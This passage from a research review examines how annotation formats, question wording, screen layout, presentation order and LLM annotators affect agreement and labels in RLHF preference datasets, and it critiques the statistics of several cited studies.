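| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Chatbot responses | 0.38 | 0.40 |

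The studies use different versions of kappa and alpha, so the figures can be compared within a row but not between rows. Agreement is higher with direct choice in every study, by 0.01 to 0.07. The largest gain is from the study in which experts always did the comparisons second.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also checked whether the same items were ambiguous in both formats, counting an item as ambiguous if its two annotators were at least three points apart. The two sets of ambiguous items had an overlap of only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets, and they conclude that difficulty depends more on the task than on the item. That conclusion is too strong, because with only two annotators, one careless answer can make an easy item count as ambiguous, and a hard item is missed if both happen to agree. An item with a 30% chance of a large disagreement in each format would count as ambiguous in both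 only 9% of the time, even if it were equally difficult in each.

### What a comparison removes

The usual argument for comparisons is that people use rating scales differently. A comparison does not require annotators to agree on what a 3 means. The painting experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, although all of them had seen reference paintings for each score and could look at them again while working. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, and another 81% of the time.

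This argument explains less of the measured gain than it seems to. Suppose a lenient annotator scores two responses 5 and 4, and a strict one scores them 3 and 2. Their scores disagree, but both prefer the first response. In all three studies, the same person rated both outputs, so differences in leniency cancelled out when the researchers derived preferences from the scores.

Two other problems with scoring do not cancel out. An annotator's standards may drift between scoring the first output and the second, particularly if many other items come in between. A coarse scale also produces ties between outputs that the annotator could tell apart. The expert who gave 81% extreme scores must have tied at least about a third of all possible pairs, because so many paintings shared a score. Direct comparison avoids both problems, which may explain its modest gains.

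The benefit could be larger for a developer who has different people score the two responses. If a lenient annotator rates the worse response 4 and a strict one rates the better response 3, the derived preference is wrong. None of these studies measured how often that happens, because it could not happen under their designs.

Pairwise comparisons that allow ties still have one kind of scale difference, because each annotator has to decide how small a difference is too small to count. The painting experts' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, which shows how much this threshold varies between people.

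### Ratings that contradict choices

Two formats can produce similar agreement between annotators but different labels. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and three-way choices (first, second or equal) for responses from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. They report that the two formats disagree on about 60% of comparisons, and on 59.4% of the 500 that people judged.

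| Outcome | Share of 500 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same label in both formats | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% |
| Opposite responses preferred | 14.2% |

Most of the contradictions involve a tie in one format. Outright reversals are much rarer, but they make up about a third of the comparisons with no tie in either format. In one case, annotators who compared the responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but in the ratings the dense response lost marks for its density and for not following the task.

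The format may not have caused these contradictions, because people also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person's choice with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side chose a tie. Applying the same rule to the table above gives 40.6% plus half of 45.0%, or 63.1%, so switching formats produced about as much disagreement as switching people. The two figures are not exactly comparable, since one involves a majority vote, but they suggest that much of the reported inconsistency is ordinary disagreement over close pairs. Bansal and colleagues also found that the inconsistent pairs were closer in quality.

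It would help to know whether the same people gave both answers in Bansal and colleagues' data. Zhao and colleagues say they did, but Bansal and colleagues refer to "the annotators responsible for rankings", which suggests a separate group. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, the same student labelled each pair in both formats, giving the same label on 60% of pairs and opposite labels on 12%. Some of those reversals would presumably have occurred even if the student had repeated the task in one format.

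Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the format matters for training. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, in both cases using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of people, and used each to select the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. Human judges then compared the selected responses with those of a stronger model. Alpaca's win rate was 33.9% without selection, 39.2% with the ratings-based reward model and 45.1% with the choice-based one. When the judges rated responses instead, the ratings-based model raised the win rate by 5.0 points and the choice-based one by 4.3. They conclude that each reward model does better when evaluated in the format it was trained on. But the evaluation used only 553 prompts, which gives each win rate a margin of error of about four points, so the 0.7-point lead for ratings is weak evidence that the ratings-based model did better.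 There is better support for the finding that the choice-based model's advantage in side-by-side evaluation disappeared when people scored the responses separately.

### Ranking several items

Ranking did much better in an earlier study involving one of the researchers behind the summary pilot. In *Comparative judgments are more consistent than binary classification for labelling word complexity*, Gooding, Kochmar and colleagues (2019) asked 30 native English speakers to judge which words in a sentence would be hard for language learners. In one interface, annotators clicked every word they considered complex, with a minimum of three. In the other, they ranked a given set of words by difficulty. Average kappa was 0.68 for ranking and 0.39 for clicking. Ranking took 29 seconds per sentence, compared with 39 for clicking.

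The gap of 0.29 is far larger than any in the table of direct choices, but annotators did not judge the same set of words in the two tasks. For the ranking task, the researchers chose the words in advance, using earlier annotations to give each sentence words of high, medium and low difficulty. People will easily agree on how to order "politicizing", "warily" and "trip". In the clicking task, annotators had to find the complex words themselves and decide where complexity begins. Gooding, Kochmar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for the pre-selection or for differences between the interfaces. The result shows that people can reliably rank clearly different items, whereas RLHF annotators often rank outputs of similar quality.

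Machine translation researchers have longer experience with rankings. According to Song and colleagues, the organisers of the field's annual evaluation campaign moved from five-point scales to rankings of five translations in 2007, partly to improve agreement, and later converted the rankings into pairs. They switched to scores from 0 to 100 in 2016 and to error marking in 2021. Song and colleagues suspect that comparing more than two outputs adds mental effort and may lower agreement, but they did not test this. None of the studies here had people judge the same outputs both in pairs and in longer lists.

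### Sliders, a dial and a grid

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) proposes a more elaborate response format for preference labels. For each response, the annotator sets one slider for support and another for opposition, and the interface displays the remainder of 100% as hesitation. An unsure annotator might enter 30% support and 20% opposition, leaving 50% hesitation.

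Du reports average agreement of 0.67 for a forced choice, 0.72 for a five-point scale and 0.79 for the sliders. Only five professional annotators used each format, so one unusually careful group could account for the whole difference. Du gives no source for two of the three datasets, calling them only a "Safety Evaluation Dataset" and a "Summarization Dataset". Du also writes that the groups labelled the same 1,000 examples from each dataset, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that 20% of the examples overlapped between groups.

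The agreement measure is a more basic problem. Du defines one only for the sliders:

agreement = 1 − (sum of distances between all pairs of annotators) / (k(k − 1)).

Here k is the number of annotators, and the distance between two answers runs from 0 to 1. Since k annotators form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, the formula subtracts half the average distance. The result can never fall below 0.5, or below 0.6 with five annotators. If annotators set the sliders at random, with every permitted combination equally likely, the average distance would be 0.36 and the formula would give 0.82, which is higher than the 0.79 Du reports for real annotators. The printed formula may be a mistake, and Du may have subtracted the full average distance. Random slider answers would then score 0.64, while random forced choices would score 0.5. Either way, the figures for the three formats are not comparable.

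Du also compared the sliders with a circular dial in three segments and with a two-dimensional grid for choosing support and opposition together. Du reports only, in one sentence, that the sliders had the best balance of usability and annotation quality, and gives no figures or number of participants. This section of the paper also describes three sliders, although the main interface has two and calculates hesitation automatically. The study provides no usable evidence about which of these controls produces better agreement.

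### When both outputs are bad

Without a shared scale, a preference label cannot show that both outputs are bad. In one of the Anthropic prompts in Dsouza and Kovatchev's paper, a user asks whether someone with a shellfish allergy can eat three shrimp. The response advises against it but adds that serious consequences are very unlikely. If the alternative were just as dangerous, annotators might still agree on which was better written, and the label would look like any other. Two ratings of 1 would expose the problem. A tie option would not, since a tie between two excellent answers looks the same as a tie between two harmful ones.

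Exam boards face a similar trade-off in choosing between conventional essay marking and pairwise comparison or ranking. *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* (2022) notes that these alternatives provide less diagnostic information about a student's work and make it less clear how examiners reached their judgements.

Researchers have tried to keep both kinds of information. Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to order the paintings, and fixed the ends and middle of the scale with ratings on which the experts closely agreed. Dsouza and Kovatchev pooled their students' ratings and choices as four labels for each pair, but agreement did not improve. Side-by-side error marking keeps both kinds of information more directly, because each translation still receives its own score. Song and colleagues' translators marked the output of one English-German system twice,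 next to a different system's output each time, and its average score hardly changed. However, side-by-side marking took about 20% longer per output than marking one translation at a time, while side-by-side choice took about 60% less time than marking one at a time.

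## Experiments on question wording, screen structure and presentation

In the comparisons of scoring and choice, the same people usually did both tasks, so practice on one could affect the other. Experimenters can avoid this by randomly assigning each person to one version of the screen, a method survey researchers have used for decades. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, give the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television, where changing that one word alters people's answers. Researchers have begun to test labelling screens this way, though mostly with paths on a grid or tweets instead of chatbot responses, and usually without measuring inter-annotator agreement.

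### Two ways to judge a path

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised April 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether asking annotators a different question changes their preference labels. Participants compared pairs of short paths that a delivery van took across a grid. The van usually loses one point per move, gains one for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught participants these values first so that they could check which rule each set of labels followed.

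One possible rule is partial return, the sum of the rewards along the path shown. Another is regret, which measures how much the van's decisions cost it compared with the best possible decisions:

regret = best score from the start − (partial return + best score from where the path ends).

Suppose the van starts five moves from its destination. Path A takes three moves straight towards it. Path B takes three moves directly away from it and ends on a coin.

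| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −3 + 1 = −2 |
| Best score from where the path ends | −2 + 50 = 48 | −8 + 50 = 42 |
| Best possible final score | 45 | 40 |
| Regret | 0 | 5 |

Path B is better by partial return, because the van picks up a coin. Path A is better by regret, where lower is better, because it ends with the van close to its destination. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose B 73% of the time if partial return is used in place of reward, and A more than 99% of the time if regret is used.

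A developer has to assume one of these rules to fit a reward model, and most assume partial return. If annotators judge by regret instead, the fitted rewards will be wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the assumed rule, whereas other researchers have looked for a rule that describes people better.

### Changing only the question

The neutral version of the screen showed the question "Which path do you prefer?" A second version used "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to judge by partial return. A third used "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to judge by regret. Nine people used each version, and each person labelled 50 pairs.

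Only the question about immediate outcomes had a significant effect (p < 0.05), which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe as relatively small. Partial return correctly predicted 54.8% of labels under the neutral question and 65.2% under the immediate-outcomes question. The question about decision-making made no detectable difference. Regret predicted 69.9% of labels under the neutral question and 68.7% under the decision-making question. People already tended to judge by regret, which left less room for a question to increase that tendency.

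The p-value overstates the evidence for even the significant result. The statistical tests treat the labels as independent, but only nine people produced the roughly 440 labels in each group. A correlation of just 0.05 between labels from the same person would widen the margin of error on the 10.4-point rise from about ±6.5 points to about ±12. The researchers also excluded 33 of their 60 recruits for failing a test of the rules or an attention check. Recruits took both tests after seeing their version of the question, so the wording could have affected who remained.

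None of these percentages measures inter-annotator agreement. Within each version, no two people labelled the same pair, apart from the final attention check, so the experiment could not show whether wording affected agreement. Agreement also cannot be inferred from how well a rule fits the labels. Annotators who all judged strictly by regret would agree perfectly, but partial return would predict their labels badly. If a new question led half of them to judge by partial return instead, the fit to partial return would improve and agreement would fall.

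A follow-up experiment added chance to the grid. A van that entered a tunnel came out of another tunnel at random, so a sensible decision could turn out badly. Regret doesn't account for that bad luck, but a third rule, change in expected return, includes it by comparing the van's prospects at the end of the path with its prospects at the start. The researchers wrote a new question to encourage people to use this rule: "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They also reused the question about decision-making, with ten people in each group.

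Neither question significantly shifted labels towards its intended rule. The "start with" question significantly shifted them towards regret, which it was not meant to favour (p < 0.05 in the main text, p < 0.01 in an appendix). This could be chance, since the researchers made several comparisons and again treated labels as independent, but it is a good reason to test a question on annotators before using it. For the first experiment, the researchers had chosen their wording by a vote among themselves.

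### Displaying a score and training people to use it

Larger changes to the procedure had larger effects. In one experiment, with about 40 people per group, the screen displayed each path's partial return or its regret, with no instruction to use these figures. In another, with ten people per group, the researchers taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities, gave them practice pairs with feedback and told them to choose by that quantity. The table shows how often each rule predicted people's labels, without and with the change.

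| Change | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Display the figure | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train people to use it | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Reword the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The first experiment used different pairs and a different neutral question from the other two, so the starting points are not directly comparable. Still, displaying a number had a striking effect, given that people could ignore it. A developer could not copy this intervention, because calculating the number requires the rewards that the labels are supposed to reveal.

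Training is practical, but the experiment did not isolate its effect, because the trained groups also answered a different question. For example, people who had learned partial return were asked "which path has the highest score so far?", which nearly tells them how to answer. The wording may therefore explain some of the effect in the second row.

The effect of training also depended on how hard the rule was to apply. Participants learned a rule on the delivery grid and then labelled paths in a new space-themed grid. Training on partial return raised the share of labels that partial return predicted from 60% to 86%, but training on regret left the share that regret predicted at about 73%. Participants trained on regret reported more difficulty concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the extra calculation tired them.

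Training may also make labels less valid. Participants in the first training experiment rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.3 for regret but 4.2 for partial return, so people trained in partial return were often applying a rule they did not believe in. If a whole workforce did this, annotators would probably agree with each other more, but their labels would reflect their own preferences less.

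Labels that fitted the assumed rule better did not always produce a better reward function. The researchers fitted rewards to each set of labels and checked whether a van that maximised them would drive well. Both reworded questions in the first wording experiment led to near-optimal driving more often than the neutral question. Labels from people trained in partial return fitted the assumed rule far better than those from untrained people, but did worse on this test. The researchers attribute this to a known difficulty in recovering rewards from partial returns.

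These results give little guidance on which question to ask about chatbot responses. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, most RLHF for language models treats a response as a single step, which largely removes the difference between the rules. The experiments show that people who know exactly what counts as good can still label differently depending on the question or information on the screen. Annotators comparing chatbot responses have no list of point values, so wording might matter more for them.

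### One screen or several

Kern and colleagues studied how to divide two questions between screens. They randomly assigned 917 people to one of five versions of a task that involved labelling tweets for hate speech and offensive language. A tweet could receive both labels or neither. Every version used the same 3,000 tweets and definitions, and three people labelled each tweet in each version.

| Version | Arrangement | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
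|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | For each tweet, hate speech and then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | For each tweet, offensive language and then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Putting both labels on one screen produced the fewest labels of each kind. Kern and colleagues offer two explanations. Annotators could select both labels, but some may have selected the first that seemed to apply and moved on. Seeing the categories together may also have made annotators think too hard about the difference between them. The hate speech button always came first, and the researchers say they should have added a version with the buttons reversed.

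Question order mattered most when annotators went through the tweets twice, once for each question. They labelled 59.0% of tweets offensive if that question came first and 54.4% if it came second. They were also slightly less likely to label tweets as hate speech on the second pass. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue but did not test for it. When annotators answered both questions after each tweet, order made almost no difference to the share labelled offensive and changed the share labelled hate speech by 1.4 percentage points. The researchers report that the 1.4-point difference is significant, though a simple calculation that treats all the labels as independent puts it at only about two standard errors.

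An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, Beck and colleagues (2022), found a larger order effect. Annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. For offensive language, the rates were 33.8% when the question came first and 35.4% when it came second, so coming first raised the rate only for hate speech.

Kern and colleagues measured agreement between versions of the screen, not between annotators using the same version. They took the majority label for each tweet in each version and calculated Krippendorff's alpha for every pair of versions. Alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Without a comparison between two groups using an identical screen, one cannot tell how much the design contributed to these seemingly low figures.

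For offensive language, labels from version A, which used a single screen, had an average alpha of 0.65 with labels from the other four versions, while those four averaged 0.72 with one another. The single screen therefore seems to have changed which tweets people called offensive. Kern and colleagues have published all the individual labels, so other researchers could check whether annotators agreed with one another more in some versions than in others.

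The researchers also trained BERT, a text model with about 110 million parameters, on the labels from each version. BERT predates modern chatbots, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on tweets with the label and tweets without it, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech, depending on which version supplied the training labels. Training and testing on the same version brought no advantage. With test labels from version A, models scored below average on offensive language but higher on hate speech than with any other test labels. A reward model's measured accuracy might likewise depend partly on the screen used to collect the test labels.

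A developer who wants to know which response is more helpful and which is safer has to decide whether to ask both questions on one screen. Kern and colleagues' results suggest that the two arrangements would produce different labels, but do not show which labels would be better. The researchers do not recommend any one of their five versions, and instead suggest using several in the same project so that the dataset does not depend on the quirks of a single screen. This would probably lower measured agreement, because it adds another reason for annotators to differ.

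### Reading a response or hearing it

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had some people read chatbot responses and others listen to the same responses. They converted 100 pairs of responses from PRISM to speech with a synthetic voice. They randomly assigned participants to text or speech, and 94 passed an attention check. Each participant saw the preceding conversation as text, received the two responses one after the other, rated each on a slider from 1 to 100, and finally chose one response or a tie. About nine people judged each pair in each format.

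Agreement was similar for text and speech. For the ratings, Broukhim and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between responses. It was 0.31 with speech and 0.24 with text for a single rater, and 0.81 and 0.74 for the average of about nine raters. For the final choices, they used an alpha that gives partial credit when only one person chose a tie. It was 0.16 with speech and 0.22 with text. None of these differences was statistically significant. A stricter alpha was close to zero in both groups, but the analysis coded choices by presentation order, so two people who preferred the same response could count as disagreeing.

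However, the two groups often preferred different responses. The same response had the higher average rating in both text and speech for only 53 of the 100 prompts, close to the 50 expected by chance. As with the tweets, there is no comparison between two groups using the same form. If differences between average ratings were as reliable as the text ratings themselves, two text groups should prefer the same response for about 76% of prompts. If the reliability of those differences were only 0.4, the figure would be 63%, at the edge of the margin of error around 53%.

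A regression that accounts for variation between raters and prompts provides better evidence. Speech did not favour one response overall, but it changed preferences on individual prompts by more than chance would explain. The preferred response changed on 68% of prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation, and on 35% of the others. High agreement within one interface therefore does not guarantee that another interface would produce the same labels.

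People were also more willing to choose a winner when listening than when reading. When they did not choose a tie, their ratings of the two responses differed by an average of 28 points for speech and 42 for text. A developer who converts ratings to preference labels by treating gaps below, say, 30 points as ties would lose many more real choices from listeners than from readers. In follow-up tests, the difference between speech and text was smaller with more expressive speech, though the expressive voice also differed in speaker and speed.

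Longer responses received higher ratings in both text and audio, but the effect was about 40% larger for text. Broukhim and colleagues suggest this is because listeners cannot judge a response's length at a glance. It may also have contributed that listeners had to hear each response to the end before continuing, whereas readers could skim. A reader who skims a long answer may give it credit for detail without checking the detail. Testing this explanation would require a text screen that also prevents people from moving on too quickly.

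### Which response comes first

Broukhim and colleagues showed the responses one at a time, so they could also measure the effect of order. Participants rated the second response an estimated 2.6 points higher on the 100-point scale, and the effect was about the same for text and speech. Differences in response quality should not explain this effect, since the researchers varied which response came first.

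*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes a published set of human preference labels, similarly reports that annotators favoured the later of two responses by 5.1%, perhaps because it was fresher in their minds. This pattern was observed in the finished dataset, and researchers did not test it by showing the same pair in both orders. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of chatbot responses in several languages, did test the effect of order by repeating a random 10% of comparisons with the options reversed. Human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average.

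The two results are compatible. If annotators chose the later response regardless of content on 5.1% of pairs and otherwise favoured neither position, the later response would win 52.55% of the time and the earlier one 47.45%, a difference of 5.1 points. Reversing the order would then change about 5% of labels, leaving 95% the same. Some of the label changes in *PARIKSHA* must also come from ordinary inconsistency. The average effect of order on human annotators seems to be small, though it could be larger for close pairs or for responses too long to compare on one screen.

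Annotators who see two responses side by side can read either one first. Broukhim and colleagues fixed the reading order by presenting responses in sequence. De Langis and colleagues recorded reading order in their study of blurred text but did not assign it, so they could not isolate its effect. A direct test would reveal the left response first to half of the annotators and the right response first to the other half, while keeping both in the same final positions.

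None of these studies showed human judges the same answer both as plain text and with headings, bold type or bullet points, so the effect of formatting needs a separate test. The length result gives some reason to expect an effect, since formatting, like length, lets readers form an impression of an answer before they read it. Formatting may also make an answer easier to check, so it could improve judgements as well as distort them.

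### Language models as annotators

Developers can also have a language model produce the labels, which removes fatigue and makes it cheap to repeat the task, but the design still influences the labels. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, September 2026) reports on seven language models that labelled Kern and colleagues' 3,000 tweets under twelve task designs. The designs varied whether the model judged hate speech and offensive language together or separately, whether it received one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. The definitions and basic instructions stayed the same. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design.

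When a model repeated the same design, its labels were very consistent across three runs (median Fleiss' kappa 0.91). Agreement was lower between the majority labels from two different designs (median Cohen's kappa 0.76). Taking a majority removes some random variation, so the comparison probably understates the effect of changing the design. A developer who only reran the same prompt would not detect this effect.

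Reiter and colleagues also compared the models with Kern and colleagues' human annotators by measuring how much the share of tweets with each label varied between designs. They left out the designs that asked for confidence because none of the human versions did. The standard deviation for offensive language was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 3.3 for people. For hate speech it was 5.1 and 2.7. The human and model designs were not identical, so the comparison is approximate, but changes that affect people clearly affected the models too.

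Response order can affect language models much more than it affects people, and the bias can favour either position. In *EduBench* (2025), a test of models on educational tasks, GPT-4o chose the first of two responses three to seven times as often as the second, even after the researchers reversed the order. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found a preference for the second position. Moving the response that people had preferred from first to second raised agreement between the model and human labels from 63.0% to 69.3%. Position alone could therefore make a model look like a better or worse substitute for human annotators.

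Reiter and colleagues' results suggest that testing screen designs on a language model before paying people to use them would be unreliable. Asking about both categories together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by about 6 points, but raised the models' share by 2.7 points. The models also differed from one another. Giving them six tweets at a time increased hate speech labels for three of the seven models and decreased them for the other four. The study did not include preference labels or changes of wording, so the size of these effects on pairs of chatbot responses remains unknown.

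## Response scales, ties and agreement in published preference datasets

Few randomised experiments measure agreement on chatbot responses, but many published preference datasets come with an agreement figure for real model outputs. Their response formats range from a three-way choice to a nine-point scale. Reported agreement rates run from 56% to 82%, and kappas and alphas from 0.12 to 0.89. Much of this variation reflects how analysts scored the labels and which labels they kept, so the figures are weak evidence of which format produces the most agreement.

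### Agreement on summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe agreement in unusual detail in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. At OpenAI, they collected 64,832 comparisons, each between two summaries of the same Reddit post. Annotators first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. They then rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

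The researchers counted two annotators as agreeing if they chose the same summary, regardless of confidence, and excluded comparisons in which either was indifferent. Annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time on the training data. Most comparisons had only one label, so this figure presumably comes from the shared pool that supplied 10% to 20% of each annotator's work.

When three annotators had labelled the same comparison, Stiennon and colleagues also took the most common label. This raised agreement with the researchers' own labels from 72% to 77%, so the 77% does not measure agreement between annotators.

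The rise in agreement from 72% to 77% is some evidence of what kind of errors annotators make. If errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, a majority of three annotators would agree with a researcher 78% of the time. If all errors came from hard pairs on which everyone guesses, as in Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's model, agreement would stay at 72%. The observed 77% is much closer to the first prediction, but the researchers give no margin of error for it, and their other agreement rates have standard errors of 2 to 4 points.

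Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65%, when they compared two highly random samples from one model after reinforcement learning, to about 80%, when they compared a sample from a model without that training to a human-written summary. Agreement reached about 95% on comparisons that the researchers had discussed with each other. Discussion may have drawn attention to details that one of them had missed, but some of the increase could be deference, because the judgements were no longer independent.

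### Chatbot datasets

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the data behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. Annotators ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Those who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. This almost matches the figure for Reddit summaries, but the response format could still affect agreement, because the effects of a harder task and a better format could cancel out.

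Pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated. When the InstructGPT researchers shuffled them into the training data as separate judgements, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. This correlation also makes 36 pairs from one shared ranking much weaker evidence about agreement than 36 separate comparisons.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected Anthropic's early data in live conversations. At each turn, a crowdworker chose the more helpful and honest of two replies, or the more harmful one if the aim was to provoke bad behaviour. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply. Each worker wrote their own messages, so two workers would not normally see the same pair. To check the labels, Anthropic researchers judged about 320 of the pairs and agreed with the crowdworkers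 about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor, though they suspect the sample was harder than usual, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's collection of more than 1.4 million comparisons. Annotators chose the better response and then rated how much better it was, using four options from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". The paper reports that annotators agreed more when the responses were more distinct. It does not give agreement rates by strength with that finding, but it does report that, on helpfulness data, Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of "significantly better" choices and 54.7% of those in the weakest category. Annotators may have been close to guessing in the weakest category, or the model may have missed differences that they could see.

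More recent datasets usually collect several labels for at least some pairs. Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* asked for three to five labels on every pair. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), did the same and expanded to more than 40,000 pairs, including code and 13 languages other than English. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to label a large Chinese dataset and had three doctoral students label 300 of the pairs as a check.

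Three datasets are smaller or more specialised. For *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged each of 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogue. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) covers responses from AI agents that handle private information. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) includes a check in which three annotators compared 100 pairs of reasoning paths using four options, two of which were ties.

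The table also includes *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which tested language models as judges. Its 58 human judges, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 two-turn questions.

| Dataset | Outputs per screen | Question | Response format | Annotators per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2 | Better summary | Nine-point confidence scale | Usually 1 | 72% on side, indifference excluded |
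| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 4–9 | Preferred output | Ranking | Not stated with the figure | 72.6% |
| Bai and colleagues | 2 | More helpful and honest, or more harmful | Strength scale, no tie | 1, in live chat | 63% with researchers |
| *Llama 2* | 2 | More helpful, or safer | Choice plus four strengths | Not stated with the comparison | No rate by strength |
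| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | 2 | Better answer | A, B or tie | Several on shared questions | 63–67% with ties, 81–82% without |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | 2 | Better response | Six-point scale, no tie, plus "neither valid" | 3–5 | Weighted kappa 0.489 before filtering, 0.878 after |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 | Better response | Same as above | 3–5 | Weighted kappa 0.890 after filtering |
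| Jin and colleagues | 2 | Preferred response | A, B or tie | 3 on a sample of 300 | 76.7–80.0% |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | 2 | Preferred response | Three labels | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.52, alpha 0.59 |
| *PrivacyAlign* | 2 | Preferred response | Preference, plus leak and omission labels for each response | 2.6 on average | 78.1%, kappa 0.606 |
| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | 2 | Better reasoning path | A, B or two kinds of tie | 3 on a sample of 100 | Fleiss' kappa 0.71 |

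### How scoring a strength scale changes agreement

The last column mixes several measures, and the choice of measure can matter more than any plausible effect of the screen. Suppose two annotators label 100 pairs on the HelpSteer scale. The options are "much better", "better" and "slightly better" for each response, with scores of −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The annotators choose the same side in 70 pairs, but the same strength in only 35 of them. In the other 35 they are one step apart. In the remaining 30 pairs they favour opposite responses, though each of them only slightly. If both annotators use all six options equally often, an analyst could report any of these figures:

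| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Same option chosen | 35% |
| Same side chosen | 70% |
| Kappa on the six options | 0.22 |
| Kappa on the side | 0.40 |
| Weighted kappa, using squared differences between scores | 0.83 |

Weighted kappa is high because it treats −1 and 1 as close together, even though those labels favour different responses. A developer who plans to reduce the scale to a binary label would be far too confident in the annotators' agreement if they relied on it.

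Uneven use of the options can have a similarly large effect in real data. Annotators for *PrivacyAlign* recorded which response they preferred, whether each response leaked private information and whether it omitted something necessary. Pairwise agreement was similar for the three judgements (78.1%, 78.4% and 75.8%), but kappa was 0.606, 0.558 and 0.120. Annotators marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting something, so two people who used the label at that rate would agree 72% of the time by chance. The annotators also saw the two responses but not the agent's earlier actions or stored memories, which kept the screen short but gave them little basis for judging omissions.

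Strength ratings can still be useful when people disagree about them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compared ways of training a reward model on the same labels. The standard Bradley-Terry method, which ignores strength, scored 91.5% on RewardBench, a test of reward models. Giving stronger preferences more weight raised the score to 92.7%. Requiring a larger reward gap for stronger preferences, as Meta did for *Llama 2*, scored 91.5%, the same as the standard method. A gain of 1.2 points on one benchmark is modest, and these models were trained on labels already filtered for agreement.

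### What happens to ties

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports agreement on the MT-Bench votes with and without ties, which shows how much ties affect it. On the first turn of each question, two human judges agreed 63% of the time when ties counted as a third option, and 81% of the time when the analysis included only votes for a winner. On the second turn, the figures were 67% and 82%.

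Part of the increase in agreement when ties are excluded is due to chance, since random agreement rises from 33% with three equally used options to 50% with two. After correcting for chance, first-turn agreement is about 0.45 with ties and 0.62 without them, so most of the gap remains. The rest comes from selection, because people tend to choose a tie when the answers are close, and removing those votes leaves the easier comparisons.

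The vote counts allow a rough reconstruction. The first-turn figures cover 721 votes with ties and 479 without. If each count is a number of paired votes, the judges' choices break down as follows:

| Outcome on the first turn | Paired votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose the same answer | 388 | 54% |
| They chose opposite answers | 91 | 13% |
| Both chose a tie | 66 | 9% |
| Only one chose a tie | 176 | 24% |

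Judges chose opposite winners in only about one comparison in eight. They disagreed much more often about whether the difference was large enough to pick a winner. When one judge chose a tie, the other did so only about 43% of the time.

If the interface had not offered ties, and judges had guessed on the 242 comparisons where at least one of them chose a tie, half of those guesses would have matched and overall agreement would have been about 71%. The same opinions could produce agreement of 63% if the developer offers ties, 71% if it forbids them, or 81% if it discards them. The 71% may be a little low, because judges who had to choose might agree more often than if they guessed.

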